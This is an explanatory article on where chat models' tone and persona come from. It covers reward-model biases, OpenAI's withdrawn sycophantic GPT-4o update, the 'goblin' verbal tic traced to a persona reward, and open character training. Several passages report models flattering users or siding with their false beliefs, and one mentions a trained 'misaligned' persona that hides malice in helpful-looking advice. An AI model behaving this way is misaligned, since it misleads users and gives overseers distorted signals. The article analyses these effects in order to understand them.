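# What a language model's tone and persona reveal about its training, and what users can infer when the style changes between versions

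## Where a chat model's tone comes from

A chat model is a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time) that a developer has trained further to hold conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a series of these models, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work the same way. Regular users learn to recognise each model's manner and notice when a new version sounds different. As Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026), fans of that model complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior.

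OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) shows two models' answers to a stressed person who wanted tips for relaxing. The older model, GPT-5, began, "Here are a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress". The newer GPT-5.1 Instant began, "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal". The advice is nearly the same. Both answers suggest slow breathing, a walk outside, music, stretching and a warm bath, and both end by offering to tailor a routine. A user who switched back to the older model would get nearly the same tips without the sympathy, and might well call it curt.

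That user may have learned very little about how OpenAI trained either model. The printed request contains no name, so "Ron" must have come from somewhere else, such as an account setting or an earlier chat. At least this part of the new warmth may have had nothing to do with training.

### Tone, register and persona

People use "style" for several things that can change separately. *Tone* is the attitude a response conveys, such as warm, curt, flattering or preachy. *Register* is how formal or technical the language is, and whether it is written as prose or lists. *Persona* is the consistent character a model presents across conversations, including its apparent values.

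If someone asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat, a plain answer is "No. Throw it away. Reheating won't make it safe."

If only the tone changed, the answer might be "Sadly not, and it's such an easy thing to forget! Throw it away, because reheating won't make it safe." The facts and the everyday vocabulary stay the same, and only the attitude changes.

Changing the register might produce "Consumption is inadvisable. *Bacillus cereus* can produce a heat-stable toxin at room temperature, so reheating offers no protection." This is no warmer or colder than the original, but it suits a different reader.

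Persona is harder to identify from a single reply. A reply such as "No. Throw it away. I won't soften that, since you'd be the one who got ill" only hints at a character that puts candour above comfort. If the same model lavishly praises a hopeless business plan the next day, candour was never part of its persona.

Updates tend to change register and tone together. In October 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter replies (register) with less flattery (tone). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the average answer on OpenAI's set of health questions shrank from 3,361 characters to 2,970.

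### What training contributes

Training begins with *pre-training*, in which the developer has a network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model can write in many styles, but pre-training does not settle which one a user will see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then rambled on about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped.

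A chat model's tone comes from *post-training*, meaning all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it takes a base model, applies supervised fine-tuning, and then runs reinforcement learning.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example responses. OpenAI's examples come from human writers and existing models. The model learns from these examples how to structure an answer, but it can also pick up their stylistic habits, so phrases that an older model often uses may pass into a newer one.

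A small number of examples can change how a model sounds. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, a paper that Lambert discusses, proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that the later stages mostly teach it which format to use with people. Lambert rejects this as a general account because reinforcement learning now also teaches models to reason at length, which raises their scores on hard problems. But he accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. A striking change in tone can therefore come from a small change in training.

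In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from ratings of its own responses instead of copying a text. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them. Training then makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A score used this way is called a *reward signal*. OpenAI says it wants its signals to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them.

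Software can check some of these directly, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result. Nobody can write such a check for "pleasant to read", so developers commonly train a *reward model*. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. In the standard version, each response gets a single score *r*, and the gap between two scores gives the odds:

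P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. The score combines everything that influenced the people comparing the answers. If they even slightly prefer longer or warmer answers, the score reflects that preference as well as their judgement of accuracy. Lambert names bias towards length as one of the method's known problems, and he attributes much of a model's style to this stage of training.

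The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and this choice can change the model's tone. As an invented example, suppose one signal scores correctness and another scores how much users like a reply, each from 0 to 1. A plain reply that corrects the user's mistake gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for liking. A warm reply that lets the mistake pass gets 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight, the plain reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. With equal weights, the warm reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Changing only the weights can therefore favor replies that let mistakes pass, even if nobody decided that the model should stop correcting people. OpenAI suspects that a similar shift contributed to *sycophancy* in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

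OpenAI says that an update to a ChatGPT model often combines many small adjustments that its staff have tested separately. So even when a new tone comes from post-training, it may not come from any single decision.

### What the product adds afterwards

The text and software between the trained model and the user's screen can also change the tone, but they don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

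The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, and users usually can't see it. A single sentence in it can make a model chattier for everyone. In its *Model Release Notes* for January 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Nineteen days later, it announced that the same model would sound more "measured and grounded", but didn't say how it made the change. A user would have noticed both changes in tone but couldn't have told from the replies whether they had the same kind of cause.

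Developers who build products on a model write their own system prompts, whose effect on tone depends on the model's defaults. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 Astra describes it as more concise than earlier models and, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, suggests that developers revisit old instructions such as "be concise". An instruction written to shorten a wordy model's answers could make a more concise model sound brusque.

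Users' settings and chat history also affect a model's tone. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI offered preset styles including Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Efficient, and began testing separate controls for warmth and emoji. Changes to these settings take effect immediately, even mid-conversation. The effect of memory is less visible. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant could draw on past chats, saved files and a connected Gmail account unless the user opened a temporary chat. Remembered details can make a reply sound intimate even when the model's general manner is no warmer than before. OpenAI tells users that the background they have shared carries over to a new model, though the tone may change.

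Chance also affects tone. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, in a process called *sampling*. If a model opens 60% of its answers to some question with a friendly phrase and 40% without one, two replies from the same model will differ in this respect 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Someone who compares a single reply from last month with a single reply from today could easily mistake this random variation for a new personality.

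Finally, the software that serves the models decides which model answers and how long it works on the reply. In March 2026, OpenAI began using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to answer paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it retired GPT-5.1 that month, existing conversations continued on newer models. In January, it had mistakenly shortened one of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings, which it did not restore until February 4. Any of these changes could alter how a reply reads.

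Tone can also differ between modes of a single app. For TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone*, a journalist typed "How are you?" into two of ChatGPT's modes in November 2026. Work mode answered, "I'm doing well, Graham. Good to hear from you." Chat mode added a smiley, joked about the Monday ahead and asked about his morning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the models in Work as separate from those in Chat, so the difference could come from the modes' instructions, the models' training or both.

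One product name may cover several versions of a model, so the name alone doesn't identify the version. In August 2026, ChatGPT's Chat mode got a new GPT-5.6 Sol while Work kept the old one, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguished the two by month of release. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a model's weights that can be requested by name. Requesting the same snapshot twice rules out a change of weights, but the system prompt, settings, memory and randomly sampled words can still differ.

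### Three meanings of "training objective"

Even if a user could remove all of that and see only the trained model's output, "the objective" behind its tone could still mean at least three things.

The *intended objective* is what the developer wants the model to do, as stated in a specification or constitution. OpenAI states its intended objective in the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. The *rewarded objective* is the behaviour that scored higher in training. The *learned objective* is what the trained model tends to pursue, which may differ from both.

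A developer might want a model to give honest, kind feedback on people's writing. If the people who compare its replies slightly but consistently prefer those that open with a compliment, even when the draft is poor, then compliments on writing will earn higher scores, which nobody intended. After release, a user might paste in a column of blood-pressure readings and get the reply, "What a wonderful set of numbers!" The raters would have marked that reply down, but the training examples were all essays and stories, and from them the model learned to praise whatever a user submits.

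The learned objective can also end up closer to the intention than the scores were. For example, if supervised fine-tuning has already given the model a firm habit of frank criticism, a weak reward for compliments may barely change that habit.

The reward used to train a chat model can differ from what its developer intended. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The trained model can also differ from the developer's intentions. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 Model Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. The GPT-5 models' habit of bringing up goblins was not in any specification either.

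Whether a model's tone reflects its objective depends on which objective one means. Tone reflects the learned objective in the limited sense that it is part of the model's behaviour, but inferring that objective from tone is risky. One would expect constant praise from a model that pursues approval above all else, but also from one that picked up a gushing opening line and still corrects people's mistakes. Only a case where the truth would displease the user can distinguish the two.

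Tone is limited evidence of what reinforcement learning rewarded. This training pushes a model towards responses that score well, so persistent warmth is some reason to think that warm responses did. But the warmth could equally have come from the example responses or from one line in a system prompt, and users can't check because they never see the scores.

A user can compare a model's replies with the published specification that states its intended objective. If the specification discourages flattery and the model flatters anyway, that suggests something went wrong between the document and the reply. A match is much weaker evidence about training, since a system prompt can produce it without any training at all. The specification also now offers less to check tone against. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October revision removed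 most of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that the manner of an answer should follow each user's preferences. Under that rule, OpenAI could have intended both a warm reply to one person and a curt reply to another.

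## How reward signals produce a style nobody asked for

People who compare pairs of answers for a developer record which one they prefer, but often don't record why. A reward model trained on these choices therefore learns whatever the preferred answers have in common, which can include bullet points or an opening compliment as well as quality. Training a chat model on the reward model's scores can then give it habits that nobody at the company wanted.

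### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The *Bradley-Terry model*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−gap). For each pair of answers that people have compared, the training software uses it to calculate P, the probability of the choice they made. The software then adjusts the reward model's weights to shrink a penalty, −ln P. If both answers have the same score, the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, it is 0.13.

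This penalty does not distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of comparisons behind many of the best open reward models. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would do best by scoring answers with lists ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher than answers without them. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, which would be worth about 0.18 points.

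A real reward model processes the whole text, so it can partly learn whether the answer with the list was also better. But detecting bullet points is much easier to learn than judging whether a medical explanation is right. Where the two usually go together, relying on bullet points lowers the penalty almost as well as judging correctness. Researchers call such a feature *spurious* because it accompanies quality in the training pairs without making an answer better.

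### Which features earn points

By 2024, researchers had shown this effect for length and for agreement with the user. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers in the comparison data. Sharma and colleagues found that whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of whether people prefer it.

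A long answer may win because it contains more useful facts, though, so a correlation between length and preference is weak evidence that people prefer length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared answers that differed as little as possible apart from the feature being tested. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result back into a plain version, so that GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in the pair. For example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight became one that began "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". People made three judgements of each pair, and the majority decided which answer won.

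Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one feature. The models picked the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People chose the lists about as often as the models did, but for jargon and vagueness the models went against the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 when a reward model chose and −0.12 when people did. So people mildly disliked what the models favoured, even though the people who labelled the Skywork pairs had leaned slightly towards jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed because a feature stands out more when nothing else differs between two answers.

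The four reward models favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did. But when the researchers asked three commercial chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to judge the pairs, the chat models picked the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Developers also use chat models as graders, so replacing human raters with them could make sycophancy worse.

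Reward models have improved since the early studies, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found biases in all five they tested, including the one that led a public ranking. To test whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, they kept only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The best reward model then gave the user's wrong answer the higher score in 23.7% of cases, and the worst did so in 63.3%.

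They also found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without a hedge than when the same answers had one. Training a chat model on such scores would push it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

Reward models can overcorrect for a bias towards long answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer with two correct ones of about 170 and 480 words. The oldest model favoured the long answers. The developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove that bias, but these models penalised length so heavily that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. If a chat model becomes curt between versions, the cause may therefore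 be an overcorrected reward model rather than a decision that users want less conversation.

The scores even depended slightly on which language model a text resembled. Fein and colleagues had ten language models compute the probability of each of 4,800 responses. They then checked whether responses to which one model assigned an unusually high probability, compared with the others, also received unusually high or low rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Training on these scores could make a chat model write more like another model without anyone having chosen that style.

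All five of these reward models are open. Those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private and could be better or worse. But the problem is common among the models that outsiders can test. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance when the better answer has the plainer style, and *BiasReducer* (September 2026) still tests for scores inflated by length, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks.

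Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more broadly that because spurious features correlate with one another, stopping a model from earning points through one of them redirects training towards the rest. It says the most likely replacements for length are sycophancy and a confident manner. If that is right, users could see a new version become both briefer and more flattering, even though its developer only meant to make it briefer.

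### Why models overuse certain words

Individual words can also earn points. In 2024, observers noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people do. An overused word is the simplest kind of *verbal tic*, which is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) counts a pattern as a tic only if it appears repeatedly in comparable contexts or recurs within a long conversation.

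Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of word overuse by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The Base version has only had pre-training, while the Instruct version has also had post-training. Juzek and Ward gave both models the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had them continue the text. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's and 124.9 times in Instruct's.

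The first of these is an increase of more than 8,000%, but the percentage means little because it starts from one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words. The wider pattern is more convincing. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used all but one of them significantly more than the people who wrote the abstracts had.

This comparison can't show that human preferences were responsible, because Instruct had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and safety training. So Juzek and Ward ran a version of the rating task. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair matched in content and length, but one used many of the suspect words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked which abstract they preferred. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after careless and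 rushed responses were removed, people chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

The preference is small but too consistent to be chance. Juzek and Ward don't know where it comes from. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, or the raters' age or variety of English may matter.

The word "nuanced" was an exception. When the wordier version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Yet "nuanced" is the word whose use had grown the most. Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out to participants and put them off, as seems to happen with "delve". If so, the taste of raters in 2025 is a poor guide to the taste of whoever rated Llama's answers. The rise in "nuanced" may also have had some other cause, such as the example responses. The experiment makes it plausible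 that comparisons promote certain words, but it doesn't explain why the use of any particular word grew.

### How a small bias grows

A rater preference of just 52 to 48 can produce a habit that users notice, because reinforcement learning keeps making whatever scores higher more likely until something limits it, rather than matching the raters' proportions.

What usually holds it back is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities come apart. Training then maximises

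average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move a long way in pursuit of reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the exact solution to this problem (they use β for the inverse of the quantity here). The ideal trained model gives each response y the probability

new p(y) = old p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

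where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now take some feature, such as a creature metaphor, that adds a bonus *b* to the reward, and suppose that the rest of the reward is independent of it. Adding up the new probabilities of all responses with the feature and dividing by the total for those without it, everything except the bonus cancels out:

new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(b/β)

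Because the bonus is in an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The table assumes a feature that appears in 1% of responses and a β of 0.05. The second column shows the slight rater preference that each bonus represents, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Bonus b | Raters choose the response with the feature, other things equal | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses after training |
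|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.6 | 36% |

A feature that raters favour 55 to 45 can therefore go from appearing in one response in a hundred to more than one in three. The middle row is close to the preference Juzek and Ward measured, but theirs was for many words at once, so the preference for any single word would presumably be smaller.

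The formula also implies that this kind of training can't introduce a feature the starting model never uses, because the old odds are zero and remain zero after any multiplication. Shapira and colleagues describe optimisation as amplifying an existing bias rather than creating one.

The assumption of independence is strong, and without it the average score can mislead. As an invented example, suppose that every response correcting a user's mistake scores 0.5. Of the responses that go along with the mistake, nine in ten score 0.4 and one in ten scores 0.8, for an average of 0.44. With a heavy penalty (β = 1), training makes agreement slightly less likely. With β = 0.05, training strongly favors the few responses that score 0.8, and the odds of agreement rise about fortyfold. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to become less likely.

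Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user had a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then used a simple substitute for training, in which a model writes several candidate responses and only the highest-scoring one is kept. As the number of candidates increased, sycophantic answers became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. A model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

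Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias enters when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the misconception behind the question and mark down an answer that corrects it. If so, ratings from independent people should produce less sycophancy than ratings from the users who asked, such as those from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. The researchers haven't tested this.

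Real training also departs from the formula because it stops before reaching the ideal solution and uses a reward model trained on limited data. The percentages in the table show how quickly a bias can grow and aren't forecasts for any product.

### The goblins

The best-documented case in a commercial chat model is ChatGPT's increased use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and nobody was alarmed at the time.

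The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and OpenAI's staff looked at which conversations mentioned goblins. Many came from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining third, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

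Part of the reason was the preset's system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language and to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But mentions had been growing from one model to the next, which made OpenAI's staff suspect the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare the model's responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

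OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which left the goblins in ordinary conversations unexplained. When its staff tracked mentions during training, they found that the rate without the prompt had grown by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. In terms of the formula above, the odds had risen by a similar factor in both conditions, as though the bonus had applied to both.

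OpenAI thinks the habit then spread through the training data. Developers often reuse responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins more common in those responses, a model trained to imitate them picks up the habit before it receives any reward. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

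A loop like this can make a small bonus matter. Suppose that each generation of a model begins where the last one finished, and that training multiplies the odds of goblins by 2.7 each time, as in the top row of the table. If goblins started in 1% of responses, they would appear in 2.7% after one generation, 6.9% after two and 17% after three. Real models pass on a habit less completely, because reused responses make up only some of the training examples. But the loop can also work without the reward, since a later model can copy a habit that only an earlier one was rewarded for. In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward raised a similar worry about the internet, where the text that models write today becomes training data for later models.

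OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy preset, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy responses. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which says the model must never talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

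### How good OpenAI's evidence is

OpenAI had access to the scores, the training data and the usage figures, which no outside investigator would have had. Its account is still a reconstruction, and some parts are better supported than others.

The claim that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words is well supported. The comparison held the task constant, and one signal stood out among those that OpenAI examined. If creature words had made no difference to the reward, outputs containing them should have scored higher in around half of the datasets, not 76.2%. But OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, and according to the formula, the size of the bonus determines whether a habit merely doubles or becomes dominant. We also don't know whether the creature words themselves raised the scores. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which often mentioned goblins,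 and training would then also have made goblins more common.

Mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses, but this is weaker evidence about training, because a system prompt that asks for playfulness and strangeness might produce plenty of them by itself. Mentions also fell after the preset was retired, which shows that the preset was producing goblins, but not that the reward had taught the model to produce them.

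The spread to other conversations is the hardest part to establish. The two rates would rise together during training if the habit leaked out of the Nerdy condition, but also if something else, such as creature words in the shared training examples, raised both. Independent work does make the leak believable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, to prompts that contained a special marker. Replacing the marker with ordinary English synonyms often still brought the behaviour out, though its strength varied widely between training runs.

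GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's account of the loop, but its training began before anyone had identified the faulty reward, so that reward may have affected GPT-5.5 directly as well as through the inherited examples. OpenAI doesn't separate these two effects.

OpenAI could have settled most of this with a controlled experiment, by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, only one with the Nerdy reward, and counting mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. The company reports no such experiment. Its eventual fix doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, because it removed the reward and filtered the data together. On the published evidence, the Nerdy reward very probably made goblins more common under the Nerdy prompt. It is also the best available explanation for their spread elsewhere, though how much of that spread it accounts for is unknown.

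### What a verbal tic reveals

Outsiders had found the habit and the instruction against it before OpenAI published its explanation. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee had searched his chat logs and found that one of his GPT-5.5 agents had used "goblin" several times in one day. The reporter couldn't tell why the instruction existed. One possibility was that the creature names had been planted to detect attacks on the system prompt, but a whole category of animals seemed too orderly for that.

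Someone who guessed at that point that OpenAI's training had somehow favoured whimsical metaphors would have been right. In that loose sense a tic, like any persistent habit, is evidence about what training rewarded. But they couldn't have inferred much more. The replies contained no evidence that the reward was for one preset, used in 2.5% of responses, and the reward behind a tic may have acted on an earlier model than the one the user is talking to.

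The goblin references were a much poorer guide to what OpenAI intended. The Nerdy prompt asked for a wise and playful mentor with a passion for truth and critical thinking, which nobody could have worked out from frequent mentions of gremlins. The references also don't show that OpenAI cared less about accuracy, since correct answers can mention goblins as easily as wrong ones.

The goblins were informative only because no developer would plausibly have asked for them, so they were probably an accident. Users can't infer the same about a friendlier or more curious manner, because developers often train those traits deliberately.

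## How developers train a persona on purpose

*Character training* is post-training meant to give an assistant particular traits, such as curiosity or candour. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but neither has published its full training method. Researchers have built an open version and tested it on small models, which gives the best view of how such a method can work.

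### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec used to set a default tone, which OpenAI summarised as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" when it introduced the February 2025 version. OpenAI also expected its models to depart from some defaults. In the April version (OpenAI, 2025), a *guideline* is an instruction that the model can set aside because of context, even if nobody has explicitly told it to. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

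OpenAI organised the October 2026 version, which lacks most of the old style guidance, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. These conditions don't require a warm tone, since a curt reply could meet all three.

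OpenAI infers each user's style preferences from their feedback and context, but it kept a firmer rule about opinions. Infobae reports that the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and that it shouldn't guess at one from what the person seems to want to hear. The Spec therefore allows a friendlier reply to someone who mentions that they love a certain diet, but not a more favourable verdict on the evidence for it.

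In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. If he is right, the loss of the style guidance doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI wants its models to behave very differently. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

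*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character, values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and used words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

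*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow such documents, quotes an earlier list of the traits Anthropic wanted: "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". These traits belong to persona more than to tone, since an open-minded reply can be warm or dry.

Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models can fall short of the companies' descriptions of them. Anthropic promises to report the gaps openly, for example in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes about its models. According to CNA, OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models internalise the Spec's principles, so it evidently regards training a model to match the document as an unsolved problem.

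### From ten statements to a trained character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a version of that step that anyone can inspect. They gave 11 personas to each of three small open models that had already been through ordinary post-training: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Some personas mostly concerned manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Others involved values, including a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

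The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's 2023 constitution instead consisted of instructions for choosing between two responses, and dealt more with their content.

To create pairs of answers for training, the researchers then put the statements in the system prompt of a fourth model, GLM 4.5 Air, told it to play the role, and had it answer a large set of prompts. The small model answered the same prompts without these instructions. The researchers counted the role-played answer in every pair as the preferred one, so nobody had to compare the answers by hand.

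They trained the small model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that needs no separate reward model. Solving the earlier formula for the ideal trained model for the reward gives

r(y) = β × ln(new p(y) / old p(y)) + β × ln Z

The last term is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The training software then uses the same Bradley-Terry penalty that is used to train a reward model, but reduces it by adjusting the chat model itself.

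Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose training has made the small model 1,000 times more likely to write the role-played answer than it was at the start, and 1,000 times less likely to write its own old answer. The gap is then 0.1 × (6.9 + 6.9), or about 1.4, and the penalty has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. A thousandfold change sounds drastic, but the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its pieces. In an answer of 300 pieces, each piece only has to become about 2.3% more likely on average. A model can therefore take on a new manner through a great many slight changes in word choice. (The researchers also added two smaller terms, one to keep the training stable and one to encourage direct imitation of the preferred answers.)

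In the last stage, the newly trained model wrote its own training material. The researchers gave it ten prompts for self-reflection, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and collected 1,000 responses to each. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, with the same persona on both sides. In one, two sarcastic models described the process of watching paint dry in extreme detail. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 transcripts.

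OpenAI thinks its goblins spread in much the same way, when it reused a model's responses as training examples. Maiya and colleagues reused responses deliberately, to teach the model finer details of the character than ten statements could contain. Some of the finished persona therefore came from the model's own writing, so even deliberate training can produce traits that the developer never chose.

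### What the training changed

When the researchers asked the original Llama where to buy steroids, it replied, "I can't help with that." The casual version wrote, "Honestly, I'm not really comfortable helping with that kind of thing", and suggested seeing a healthcare professional. The sarcastic version wrote that the user presumably wanted to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. All three refused, so in this example the training changed only how the model worded its refusal.

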